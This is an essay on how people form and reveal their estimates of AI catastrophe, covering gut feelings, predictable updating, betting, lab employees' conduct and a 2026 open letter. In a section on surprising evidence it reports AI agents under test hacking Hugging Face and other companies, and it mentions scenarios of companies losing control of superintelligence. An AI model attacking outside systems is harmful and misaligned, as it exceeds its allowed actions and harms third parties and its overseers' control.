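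Carlsmith at first took his own lack of fear as an important sign that the case for AI risk might be weaker than it looked. He now gives it less weight, but he still thinks people whose feelings or actions don't match their stated beliefs should ask why. He also warns that someone who urges you to ignore your gut may be trying, knowingly or not, to get past a useful defence.

### Distrust of clever arguments

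The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes one such defence in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), a post on his blog Slate Star Codex. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, which rewrites ancient history, and thought it was obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals and couldn't believe he had been so foolish. Replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he changed his mind several more times. He stopped going back and forth by reading other cranks, some of whom argued almost as well for theories that couldn't all be true.

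Alexander decided that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and that he would accept what professors of archaeology think. He uses the term "epistemic learned helplessness" for refusing to let an argument change your mind, however good it sounds, in a field where you can't judge arguments. Bayes' rule supports this, because if a false theory would sound just as convincing as a true one, the fact that a theory sounds convincing doesn't change the odds that it's true. He thinks that most people are in this position most of the time, and that without such a defence a politician or a swindler could talk them into anything.

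*Against doom and pause AI*, segyges's guide to sceptical writing, raises a similar suspicion about AI. It claims that people believe in inevitable doom more because it is a compelling meme than because of any particular argument. If so, Nora would have come across persuasive arguments for doom whether or not they were sound. The same could be true of reassuring arguments, which people also like to repeat.

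This gives Nora a reason to lower her estimate, but one unrelated to her calm. Someone who was terrified of AI and couldn't judge the arguments would have the same reason. It also wouldn't take her estimate to zero. If she deferred to experts, as Alexander did, she would end up near 5 to 10%, the median estimate from AI researchers in the AI Impacts surveys.

Alexander admits that the defence has a drawback. People who never develop it are more likely to become cranks or even terrorists, but only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted is wrong.

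He gives scepticism some, but not decisive, weight in his AI forecast. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, from June 2026, he gives a 50% chance that AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge work jobs by 2034, and a 75% chance by 2045. He reserves part of the remaining 25% for the possibility that he is wrong about everything, and part for the rule of thumb that "Nothing Ever Happens" and the views of smart people who expect AI to be an ordinary technology.

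Other people discount the arguments much more heavily. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* describes an initial estimate of 37.5%, which its writer reached by combining probabilities for eleven claims. This seemed far too high to the writer, who cut it to 3.38% to allow for biases and omitted factors. About a year later the final estimate was 17.42%, partly because the writer had changed some of the eleven probabilities.

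### Calm about war and death

Carlsmith came to trust his calm less after considering other things that people know but don't feel. Young men have gone to war knowing that the trenches would be horrible and that some of their friends would die. They couldn't feel this among the flags and smiling relatives, and many felt it only when they reached the front. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, told Carlsmith that calling AI risk abstract is like calling the Second World War abstract in 1935, when it was abstract only because it hadn't happened yet.

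Death is an even clearer case. People know they will die, but on most days they don't feel it, and a scan showing they have a few months left can still come as a revelation. Someone who was going to live forever would presumably feel much the same on an ordinary day, so the lack of feeling is not evidence of immortality.

Carlsmith chose one danger that came true and one that certainly will. People have also been calm, rightly, about many dangers that never arrived. His examples therefore show that calm about an unfamiliar future is weak evidence of safety, but they don't show that it is evidence of danger.

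Carlsmith also noticed that his feelings could change when he had learned almost nothing new. In April 2023, researchers published a paper about 25 AI characters who lived in a simulated town and held a Valentine's Day party. When he saw a picture of the town, he felt more inclined to think that he was living in a computer simulation. A year earlier he would have said he was very likely to see something like this, but that expectation affected his feelings only once he saw the picture.

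### Predictable updating

A person who has noticed this about herself can try to correct for it in advance. Predictable updating means expecting one's credence to move later in a known direction. It isn't always a mistake, but there are limits on how far a consistent person can expect her credence to move.

Suppose Nora will soon learn whether someone has built superintelligence. Her credence in doom today should be the average of what it would be after each answer, weighted by how likely she thinks that answer is. More generally, a consistent person's credence equals the expected value of her future credence, though she may still know which way it will probably move. If she is 99% sure that a candidate has won an election and is about to open the newspaper, her credence has a 99% chance of rising to 100% and a 1% chance of falling to zero. The average is still 99%, because the unlikely fall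 is much larger than the likely rise.

The same rule limits large increases. Let c be Nora's credence now, and let q be the chance that it will ever reach k times c. Imagine that she writes her credence on a card when it first reaches that level, or, if it never does, when she finally learns the truth. The expected value of the number on the card has to be c. With probability q the number is at least kc, and otherwise it is at least zero, so

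c ≥ q × kc, which means q ≤ 1/k

Someone who puts the probability of doom at 1% should therefore think there is at most a 50% chance that their estimate will ever reach 2%, and at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%.

The limit is strictest for people with very low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at 0.00002%, or one in five million. By Carlsmith's calculation, he should have seen at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that his estimate would ever rise to 0.2%. According to Carlsmith, Thorstad later called even that figure too high and doubted that estimating the risk made sense at all. The same limit applies in reverse to extreme pessimists. Someone who is 99.99% sure of doom should see at most a 1% chance that their estimate will ever fall to 99%.

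People can also break the rule by waiting for a particular kind of evidence. Suppose a sceptic keeps his estimate of the risk below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the argument for doom. If he sees a 20% chance that one will do so in the next ten years, and he would then raise his estimate to 1%, his estimate today should be at least 0.2% (20% of 1%).

A single large increase doesn't prove that someone was inconsistent. The rise from 3.38% to 17.42% was about fivefold, so the writer should have thought it at most 19% likely beforehand, but events with that probability happen often. If most people with low estimates later made similar jumps, that would be stronger evidence of inconsistency.

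A large proportional drop is much less suspicious when the starting probability is small. *My AI vibes are shifting* reports a drop from about 5% to about 1%, which the writer calls a matter of "vibes". A person with consistent beliefs who started at 5% could have given this drop a probability as high as 96%, if she gave the remaining 4% to becoming certain of doom.

### The bet against a calm person

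Carlsmith wrote in 2023, when GPT-4 was new, and used GPT-6 as his example of a future model. Suppose that Sam was 80% sure at the time that GPT-6 would be "scary smart". He would put the probability of doom at 50% if it was and 10% if it wasn't, so his overall probability in 2023 should have been 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%.

But Sam couldn't picture such a model in 2023. When he asked himself how worried he would be if GPT-6 were scary smart, he felt only slightly uneasy and said 20%. He kept the 10% for the other case, so his overall estimate was 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10%, or 18%. He was still 80% sure that the model was coming, but his estimate was 24 points too low because he failed to predict how afraid he would later feel.

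A bettor who understands Sam better than he understands himself could exploit this. In 2023, she asks him to promise that if GPT-6 is scary smart, he will sell her, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in the event of doom. Sam expects the ticket to be worth $20 to him by then, so he agrees. GPT-6 arrives, he becomes frightened and puts doom at 50%, and he has to sell her the ticket for $30 even though he now values it at $50.

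Nobody could collect on the ticket after human extinction, but the bettor can profit earlier by selling it back to Sam for $45, which seems cheap to him. She is then $15 ahead before anyone knows whether extinction is coming. If GPT-6 isn't scary smart, his promise lapses and neither of them loses anything.

Carlsmith's 5% estimate from 2021 contained a similar gap. He also saw a 65% chance that someone would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by 2070. If nearly all the risk came from such systems, his estimate would rise to 5/65, or about 8%, once they existed. That seemed too low to him when he thought about how frightened he would be then. His later estimate of over 10% implied more than 15% once the systems existed, if he still saw a 65% chance that someone would build them.

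### When growing worry is consistent

Even if Sam thinks doom is unlikely, he should not necessarily expect to become less worried as the evidence comes in, although evidence usually points towards the truth. Grace gave Carlsmith an example. You are in a boat on a river, and you are 80% sure that there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there is one, it has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile ahead will tell you so.

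You will probably reach the first mile without seeing a sign. You will then know that there is a waterfall, and your credence in dying should rise from 8% to 10%, although you will still expect to survive. If you do see a sign, your credence in dying will fall to zero. Weighted by their probabilities, the two outcomes average 8%. Similarly, someone who thinks advanced AI is likely but probably safe can expect to worry more as it gets closer, and to relax once it has proved safe.

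The river example also shows how much more worried you can consistently become. If you reached the first mile, saw no sign and your estimate jumped to 50%, you would need another reason for the jump, such as an unusually loud roar from downstream. The example assumes that you can't hear the waterfall until you reach it, whereas AI could give earlier warnings or reassurance. Carlsmith once heard someone say he would accept experimental evidence as grounds for concern, but only theoretical arguments as grounds for comfort. No observation could make such a person less worried.

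Worry can also reasonably fall with time. Nora puts the chance of extinction by 2060 at 30%. If the danger were the same every year from 2026, ten years without a catastrophe should lower her estimate to about 22%, because fewer dangerous years would be left. Some of her growing calm would then be justified, even though psychologists might see it as habituation. But the danger probably isn't the same every year, and if it lies mostly in the 2040s, ten years without a catastrophe should reassure her much less.

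### Whether later fear deserves more trust

The bet shows that Sam's view in 2023 was inconsistent with the view he would have later, but it can't show which was mistaken. He could have avoided the loss by raising his estimate to 42%, or by resolving to stay at 20% however frightened he became. So Carlsmith's argument also needs a reason to trust later fear.

A person with a phobia of flying knows on the ground that her estimate of the chance of a crash will shoot up when she boards. She shouldn't raise it now, because she will learn nothing about the safety of the plane by boarding. Carlsmith accepts this, but he thinks AI is different because his future self will have seen much more, and he trusts people who are close to something to understand what it means. He says a soldier at the front knows what a casualty is better than a journalist does, even if the journalist has the correct number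 of casualties.

That comparison supports him only in part. The soldier understands better than the journalist how bad a death is, but he may not be better at predicting how many there will be. Similarly, someone who meets a brilliant AI model may finally grasp what "smarter than humans" means. But he would be just as impressed by a model that people could easily control, so his fear is weak evidence about whether they can control this one. His later 50% is credible only if he has reasons to think that a model this capable is hard to control, and he could have considered most of those reasons in 2023.

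Habituation creates the opposite problem. Carlsmith observes that people sometimes react surprisingly little when AI does something they had expected to find frightening, such as beating humans at chess. One reason may be that their everyday surroundings haven't changed, so it doesn't feel like the future they had feared. He says he should also count it as evidence if his future self isn't afraid, and he is right that counting only later fear would be unfair. But if people get used to AI quickly, their later calm may be no better informed than their early calm. Sam could decide in advance which reactions he will trust, for example his view after a month with the model rather than on the first day.

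Feelings also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The economist Noah Smith explains in Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026) that he had recently written a gloomy post about AI because his rabbit was sick and he was in a bad mood. He adds that, apart from his mood, he had become much more worried about a catastrophe than he was three years earlier. His readers had noticed that he sounded gloomier, but they couldn't have known how much of that came from his mood.

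How often and how far a person's estimate moves can help to separate the two. For a consistent person with credence p, the squares of all future changes add up, on average, to p × (1 − p) by the time the truth is known. For Nora, this is 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.21. That equals 2,100 changes of one percentage point (0.01² = 0.0001 each), or one a week for forty years, but only 21 changes of ten points (0.1² = 0.01 each). If her estimate swings by ten points with her mood every few days, it will make 21 such changes within about two months.

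*You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* argues that it can be rational to change one's estimate by a percentage point in most weeks, but advises against forcing such changes. It also notes that people leave emotional swings out of the estimates they report. Carlsmith says that on some days he can't see how AI could go well, and on others the argument for doom sounds too specific to be true. Grace suggested to him that people may be able to keep only part of the evidence in mind at a time. If Grace is right, Nora's calm on one morning partly reflects which considerations she happens to remember, and her average over many days is a better guide.

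### After the release of GPT-6

OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, so people no longer have to imagine GPT-6. Carlsmith never defined "scary smart", so each person has to decide whether the model qualifies. If Sam thinks it does, then in the example his estimate should now jump from 18% to 50%. Comparing what real people said before and after the release gives some idea of whether their estimates jumped in this way, but few of them answered the same question both times.

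In September 2026, Geoffrey Hinton called a 10% risk within a decade "not unreasonable". That isn't clearly higher than the 10 to 20% he gave in 2025, though the deadline may hide some increase. He added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate" (Harford, 2026, *The problem with P(doom)*). Hinton was already worried by 2023, and someone whose estimate already accounts for better models should hardly change it when those models arrive.

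Scott Aaronson's estimate moved further, from 2% for extinction in March 2023 to 5 to 50% in an October 2026 interview, depending on the definition of doom. If the definitions matched, this would be a 2.5-fold to 25-fold rise, and in 2023 he should have given at most a 40% chance to his estimate later reaching 5% and at most a 4% chance to it reaching 50%. The true change is probably smaller, because the second estimate also included scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI is one of the causes.

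Aaronson, in his blog's *Archive for the ‘The Fate of Humanity’ Category*, defends waiting for evidence. He jokes that Christians who expect him to accept Christ only after Christ returns are offering him a great deal. In the same way, he argues, people now need to believe only the front-page news about AI, not "arguments and extrapolations". His example is the claim that AI has solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about fluid flow. Such news also weakens the case for epistemic learned helplessness, since a reader can see that AI has become very capable without judging a clever argument. But the step from capable AI to extinction still rests on argument. Carlsmith would add that anyone who expected such news in 2023 should have changed their view then.

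Noah Smith's P(doom) rose tenfold before GPT-6, and he explained why to the podcaster Liron Shapira in spring 2026. A person with consistent beliefs would have given such a rise at most a 10% chance beforehand. According to Shapira's transcript, *This Top Economist's P(Doom) Just Shot Up 10x!*, Smith said he had previously been thinking mainly about one kind of danger. In 2023 he had argued that language models could only talk, so they could destroy humanity only by persuading people to do it or teaching them how. He changed his mind partly because of AI agents that act on their own.

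The 1/k rule assumes that a person has already considered every possibility and given each a probability. Real people often think of something new, and then they can't use the rule to decide how far to change their estimates. Carlsmith gives the example of someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato. She says one in 10⁵⁰, thinks for a second and changes it to one in 10⁴⁰. She has raised her estimate by a factor of ten billion, but only because her first answer was badly thought out. He says that people who discover that their old estimate was wrong should say "oops" rather than stay close to it for consistency.

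Surprising evidence is also a good reason for a large increase. In July 2026, an AI system that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Within weeks, Anthropic and Meta acknowledged hacks by their own AI tools, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*. Someone could have been sure that AI would become this capable without expecting it to attack real companies. Sam's 80% covered only how smart GPT-6 would be, so an attack could justify a further increase. A frightening but limited incident could also reassure him if it made governments act before a worse one.

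A person who is repeatedly surprised by AI progress has less excuse each time. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026), Alexander claimed that the psychologist Steven Pinker had doubted at each new version of GPT since 2019 that AI would become more intelligent. Alexander is Pinker's opponent in this debate, so his summary may be unfair. But anyone who has been surprised by several models in a row should expect the next one to be better than feels likely.

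The hacks also seem to have frightened people who already accepted the argument. *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones* is by someone who works for an AI safety organisation but had not believed there was much chance of "the really crazy stuff". The swarm is presumably the group of OpenAI agents behind the Hugging Face attack. The writer now attributes the earlier calm to a lack of technical understanding and a wish for an emotionally tolerable position. If this is accurate, the calm was not evidence of safety, because the writer would have wanted one just as much in a dangerous world.

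Jacob Coxon explains the public reaction to his resignation similarly. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* quotes him as saying that people had seen the cyberattacks and had a "latent understanding" of how severe the situation was. GPT-6, the hacks, the warnings from Anthropic's staff and the news about mathematics all came within about three months, so it is impossible to tell how much of the new alarm was a response to GPT-6 itself, or how much people could have predicted.

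Some forecasts from this period are also much lower than Hinton's. Harford describes a project involving the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, in which AI systems estimate the chance of AI disasters of different sizes. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. These estimates don't depend on whether anyone feels afraid, though AI systems learn from human writing and may reproduce its blind spots. The project also covers much smaller disasters, such as one that kills a thousand people. People will be able to check those forecasts and get the feedback that Kahneman and Klein think good intuitions require.

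### Concrete stories

If Sam's problem is that he can't picture a dangerous AI, reading a detailed story about one might help him more than correcting his arithmetic. The best-known example is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI companies might build superintelligence and lose control of it. Its offices, memos and decisions are easier to imagine than "misaligned superintelligence".

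Steven Sherman and colleagues (1985) told students about an invented disease and asked some of them to imagine having it. Students who tried to imagine it thought they were more likely to catch the disease when its symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when the symptoms were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. So Sam may be underestimating the danger because he can't picture it. A vivid story could correct that, but it could also lead him to overestimate the danger.

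A detailed story is also less likely to come true than the general outcome it illustrates. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence has about an 11% chance of happening (0.8¹⁰). Each step may seem likely as Sam reads it, so he can easily conclude that the ending is likely too. He would make the opposite mistake if he concluded that doom was as far-fetched as one particular scenario, since there may be many other ways it could happen.

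A frightening story can show Sam how he would feel if its events came true, which he got wrong in 2023. His fear is not evidence that they will happen, because a good writer could frighten him with a false story. To estimate how likely they are, he needs to compare the story with an equally detailed one in which AI turns out well. Partly for this reason, *AI 2027* has two endings, one in which AI kills nearly everyone and one in which people keep control.

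Two such stories can be mostly the same. In both, AI systems might start with data entry and customer support, then write most software, and eventually help to run large companies. In the first, they keep doing limited jobs under human supervision, while in the second, companies compete by handing their long-term planning to AI systems, until people can no longer take it back. If Sam finds the first story more believable, he can say which step of the second he doubts and look for evidence about it.

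## Whether conduct shows what people believe

Nora's friend also doubts her because she still pays into a pension, which he says she wouldn't do if she really saw a 30% chance of AI killing everyone by 2060. AI companies hear a similar complaint. Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a thread, which Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* prints in Turkish. In it, he says a common reaction to the news that AI developers fear extinction is to ask why they are still building AI if they believe that.

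The complaint is an argument:

1. Someone who sincerely believes in a grave danger acts accordingly.
2. Many people who give AI a high chance of causing extinction don't act accordingly.
3. So they don't mean it, or they believe it only weakly.

The first premise is too simple, because people act on a belief only if they also care about the outcome and think that something they do would help. Even then they may lack the willpower, like a doctor who smokes despite knowing the harm it does. On a theory like Schwitzgebel's, inaction could still mean that people only partly believe what they say, but not that they are lying.

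The comparison between AI and an unsafe plane is misleading because resigning leaves a researcher in as much danger from AI as before, whereas refusing to board keeps a passenger safe. She is more like a passenger who learns of the fault in mid-air. Most such passengers would stay in their seats even though they believed the plane was unsafe.

Her reason to act depends on how much difference the act makes:

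reduction in risk = P(doom without the act) − P(doom with the act)

Someone who thinks AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and sees nothing she can do about it, can expect to save no one by working on the problem. Someone who puts the chance at 2%, and thinks her work could lower it to 1.9%, can expect to save 8 million of the 8 billion people alive. The second person has far more reason to change her life, although she thinks this outcome is 25 times less likely.

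### Working at an AI company

Evan Hubinger, whose own estimate of the risk is above 10%, still works at Anthropic. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* quotes him as saying that the company doesn't yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to find one.

His colleague Samuel Marks wrote in a post that AI developers continue their work because of commercial incentives and because they think they are racing against less responsible developers. He does safety research at Anthropic because he hopes it will make extinction less likely.

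Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI existential catastrophe at 20% if her fairly careful company stays in the race, and at 22% if it drops out and a careless rival takes the lead. She should want her company to stay, and she can say so while still believing the 20% estimate. The Next Web calls this a trap rather than hypocrisy.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the labs' situation with a term from game theory. In a true prisoner's dilemma, each lab would do better by racing even if all the others stopped. But the labs' staff often say they would slow down if the others did. If that is true, their situation is more hopeful, because an agreement to slow down could last once everyone trusted it.

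Coxon rejects the researcher's reasoning. He says that many people at OpenAI haven't deeply taken in the risks, whereas people at Anthropic understand them but believe that nobody else will act responsibly. Open's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out that this is his interpretation of their motives. He calls entering the race an arrogant gamble, and thinks anyone who does so should be extraordinarily confident that there is no better option. So he would dispute the 22% in the example, but not the 20%.

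The defence also suits some jobs better than others. Hubinger and Marks work on safety, while Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data and becomes more capable. A pretraining researcher can say that the company would replace him if he left. If he is right, his choice changes the risk very little, and we can infer almost nothing about his credence from his staying, since he may stay because he likes the work or the salary.

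Some people keep working on AI because they expect great benefits from it. Someone who would accept a 10% risk of extinction for a good chance of ending disease has unusual values, but she may be reporting her estimate accurately. Scott Aaronson has openly said he would make such a trade at a 2% risk.

Joe Carlsmith can't give that reason. He left the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy to help design the character of Anthropic's AI model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) gives a double-digit probability that technology like Anthropic's will destroy humanity's future. He says that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that the benefits don't currently justify the risk of anyone developing it. He also thinks Anthropic may at some point have to drop out of the race on its own. These views count against his choice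 to join, and he states them openly.

### Hype, status and money

Andrew Ng, a machine learning researcher and entrepreneur, suspects that some warnings about AI are self-serving. In The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*, he lists several motives, including the familiar one of burdening competitors with regulation. Investors may conclude that a technology powerful enough to destroy the world must be worth a lot. Warnings are also an easy way to get attention, and they let a company present its own product as the safe one.

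Ng has also watched people begin with mild statements, receive praise for them and become more alarmist. They then feel obliged to stay consistent with what they have said. This would explain how someone came to believe in the danger for poor reasons, but that is different from pretending to believe in it. Ng says that a particular person's motives are hard to guess, and that he prefers to argue about policies.

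Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a valuation that could reach $2 trillion. Axios reports that people saw the post as either a terrible blunder or deliberate fear marketing. Telling investors that the company can't yet control the product it is working towards would be odd marketing, although Ng's point about powerful technology could apply even here.

One test for hype is to compare what people say in public with what they say in private. Someone marketing a product should sound more alarmed in public than in private. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers do the opposite. In a television interview excerpted in Grabien's *Fmr. Anthropic Researcher*, he calls their belief in the danger "completely genuine". He is only one witness, but he worked at two of the companies. Marks adds that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. They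 probably know more, which suggests that their concern is sincere, but they also tend to own more shares.

Ng describes a motive to overstate the danger, since a company may profit if the public believes its technology is dangerously powerful. But employees who own shares also have a reason to persuade themselves that the company can safely continue, because their wealth depends on it. They could therefore exaggerate the danger to others while underestimating it themselves.

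Carlsmith accepted this conflict of interest, at least for now. He plans to take the shares partly to give money away and partly for his own security, freedom and possible family. He says he will try to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares fall. Another Anthropic employee replied that he had never noticed his shares affecting his judgement, and a reader answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. None of this shows that either man's stated credence differs from his real one. If the shares have biased them, their real estimates of the risk are probably too low.

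### Saving, borrowing and betting

People who predict the end of the world also invite questions about what they do with their money, but an ordinary bet on doom can't pay the winner after extinction. Suppose Sam promises Nora $1,000 if AI kills everyone by 2036, and she promises him $100 if it doesn't. Nora should refuse the bet even if she is 99% sure of doom, because she could lose $100 and would be dead, along with Sam, if she won.

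She could still gain if Sam paid first, which would make the bet a loan that extinction would cancel. He gives her $100 now, and she pays him back a larger sum in ten years if the world is still here. She gains from being right only if she spends the money early, for example on a holiday.

The table shows the most she should agree to repay, assuming that she would otherwise value $100 equally now and in ten years.

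| Credence in extinction within ten years | Most she should repay per $100 | Equivalent yearly interest |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $101 | 0.1% |
| 10% | $111 | 1.1% |
| 50% | $200 | 7.2% |
| 99% | $10,000 | 58% |

Someone who shares Hubinger's estimate of 10% has reason to pay only about one percentage point more in interest than she otherwise would, so avoiding credit card debt at 20% is consistent with her belief. For someone whose estimate is 99%, the same debt looks like a bargain. If nothing were due for ten years, she would owe $619 for every $100 borrowed, but with only a 1% chance of having to pay it, her expected cost would be about $6. Never borrowing is therefore harder to reconcile with such extreme pessimism. But most lenders want monthly payments from the start, and she may care more about preventing the catastrophe than about expensive holidays.

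The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky in January 2017. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky must repay $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030. On the assumption behind the table, Yudkowsky breaks even at a credence of 50%. But even an actual bet can be poor evidence of a credence. Yudkowsky said at the time that this one didn't necessarily reflect a strong view of his. Caplan was known for winning his bets, and Yudkowsky joked that he wanted to make use of this by having Caplan bet on the world's survival.

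Nora's pension is easier to defend. Suppose she plans to retire in 2060 and each $1,000 she saves today will have grown to $3,000 by then, after inflation. A 30% chance of extinction lowers the average to $2,100, which is still more than twice what she put in. Roughly one in five American men in their mid-thirties will die before their late sixties, but people don't usually take saving for retirement as a sign that someone rules out an early death. If the chance of extinction were 99%, the average would be only $30, and she would have little reason to save.

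AI could also change how much she needs her savings without killing anyone. She will hardly need them if it makes everyone rich, but she may need them badly if it takes her job. So a critic can't use her bank statement to separate her p(doom) from her other expectations about AI.

Betting against the stock market has the same problem as other bets on doom. A short seller makes money when share prices fall, but prices might be at a record high the day before a sudden AI takeover. Carlsmith already owned shares in companies that would profit from AI when he joined Anthropic. Someone who expects AI to be very powerful can own such shares and fear the technology without contradiction, since the companies may do well for years before anything goes wrong, if anything does.

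Interest rates might show what investors believe as a group. In 2023, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued that people would save less and borrow more if they expected either extinction or a sudden leap in wealth, which would push up long-term interest rates. Rates weren't especially high, so they concluded that investors didn't expect such powerful AI within the next few decades. Investors may be wrong, and their behavior doesn't show that anyone who states a high p(doom) is insincere. A 10% risk per decade would also be hard to detect, because it would raise interest rates by only about a percentage point, and many other things move them that much.

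The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Singularity Paradox* raises a similar question about time: why do people who expect AI to transform the world within six months work hundred-hour weeks to bring about something that will happen without them, when they could go home to their families? A person who thinks the next six months will decide how things turn out, and that she can influence them, has a good reason to work harder than ever. The long hours would be strange if she thought her work made no difference.

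### Coxon's resignation

Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic in 2026 because Anthropic had a reputation for taking safety more seriously, according to RMF24's *„Igrają z naszym życiem”. Matematyk bije na alarm ws. sztucznej inteligencji*. Four months later he left the AI industry. Anthropic employees don't own any of their shares until they have worked there for six months, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he says in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI.

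The loss makes a commercial motive much less likely, though not impossible. It doesn't rule out a wish for attention, and Fortune (2026) counted over 150 million views of his post within two days. But he couldn't have relied on that. Lichtenberg (2026) observes in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that very similar earlier warnings from others never spread so widely.

His resignation is therefore good evidence that he is sincere, but it doesn't show how likely he thinks an existential catastrophe is. He told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would do later. He also thinks private companies shouldn't be deciding on their own to develop AI this dangerous. Someone could hold that view and resign over it while putting the risk at 2%, so his resignation is at least as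 much evidence of his values as of his probability estimate.

It is weaker evidence of his feelings. Axios describes the combination of competition and harder-to-monitor models as his breaking point, which suggests strong emotion, but a person can also reach a limit by calmly considering what he is willing to take part in. In his thread, he urged other researchers to consider how the next few years will really feel, which resembles Carlsmith's advice to take future fear into account before it arrives.

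Hubinger endorsed Coxon's warning and kept his job. If both men had acted purely on the size of the risk, one of them would have to be misreporting it. More likely, they disagree about where a worried person can do the most good.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, he, Hubinger and Carlsmith all signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter published on 28 July 2026. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow down automated AI research. The letter, which thezvi prints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, had 1,224 signatures from employees of leading AI companies by 29 July.

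The letter asks for the ability to slow down but doesn't call for a slowdown now. It warns that AI could advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it, but never mentions extinction. Nate Soares complained that the letter was too mild, writing that the authorities would immediately close a bridge if experts disagreed about it as they do about AI.

Most people also risked little by signing. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, and Anthropic's chief executive signed it. A copy of the list saved by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The anonymous signatories may have feared harm to their careers, but they avoided that risk by hiding their names.

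Signatories' comments show that a signature reveals little about how strongly someone believes in the risk. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic doesn't think the current pace of development is dangerous yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI says the world may urgently need a slowdown or an indefinite ban. Dylan Moore, also of OpenAI, wants the United States to keep its lead in AI. All three could reasonably want the option to slow down, despite their different views.

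thezvi goes further and says the letter shows that many employees are "terrified" of what may happen next. Some may be, but a person can ask for a fire escape without being frightened of fire.

A missing signature is even weaker evidence of what someone believes. By one count from the first day, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff. Some of the others must have disagreed, been busy or not yet heard of it. Carlsmith thought the risk was far from small, yet he had earlier chosen not to sign a different statement, which called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agreed that it was safe and the public supported it. He favoured the right kind of ban but hadn't decided what public support should mean.

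### Fear without action, and action without fear

David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, signed the July letter and commented that he felt "quite afraid" of every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. He was helping to make models more capable at the time. Signing was a small step, but his fear hadn't made him leave. Jack Clark, who helps to run Anthropic, is also deeply afraid.

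Carlsmith joined Open Philanthropy full-time in early 2019 and spent years studying the risk before he felt much fear of it. Yudkowsky has worked on the problem for most of his career and describes himself as steady. A calm person can also make a large sacrifice. Nora could set up a monthly payment of a fifth of her salary to a safety organisation and hardly think about it again, just as parents pay for life insurance for decades without being afraid of dying.

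A critic could learn more from conduct if people said in advance what would make them act. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, has come close to doing this. In an interview quoted under Carlsmith's post, he said, speaking only for himself, what he would do if he ran an AI company. If an AI could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to, he would stop building it and turn to safety research. If the signs were unclear, he would first ask what a pause could achieve, and whether other companies and governments would respond or dismiss it and keep racing.

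His first condition is clear enough to test his sincerity. If such an AI appeared and he supported building the next one, his critics would have much better evidence that he is insincere than his current job at Anthropic. The second condition is harder to test, because someone who wanted to continue could always decide that a pause would achieve nothing.

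## Whether to bring feeling into line with belief

If people can act on a danger without feeling afraid, it isn't obvious why they should try to feel afraid. Whether Nora should try depends on how fear would affect her work, her judgement and the rest of her life. Whether fear would be fitting and whether her calm is evidence about AI are separate questions.

### A student whose gut caught up

*A note of caution on believing things on a gut level*, a 2023 post by a student who ran his university's effective altruism group, describes what happened when he began to feel what he believed. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. The post responded to an essay Joe Carlsmith published that year, which encouraged people to bring their gut feelings into line with their considered view where that view is more accurate.

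About six months earlier, the student had come to feel, at a gut level, that he would die one day, probably well before he wanted to. In the same period, his feelings about AI came into line with his beliefs. He became depressed, put off his exams and lost much of his motivation to work. He thought less clearly, became worse at judging which problems mattered most, and ran his group badly. He also cared more about his own survival and less about helping others. The benefits were that he examined his beliefs about AI much more closely and engaged deeply with some philosophical questions. On balance, he thought the change had substantially reduced both his satisfaction with life and the good he did.

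His loss of altruism matters because self-interest gives a person little reason to work on AI safety. A researcher who lowered the chance of extinction from 2% to 1.9% would save millions of lives on average but improve her own chance of survival by only 0.1 percentage points, and few people could hope to make even that much difference. If fear makes her care mainly about her own life, it weakens her best reason for doing the work.

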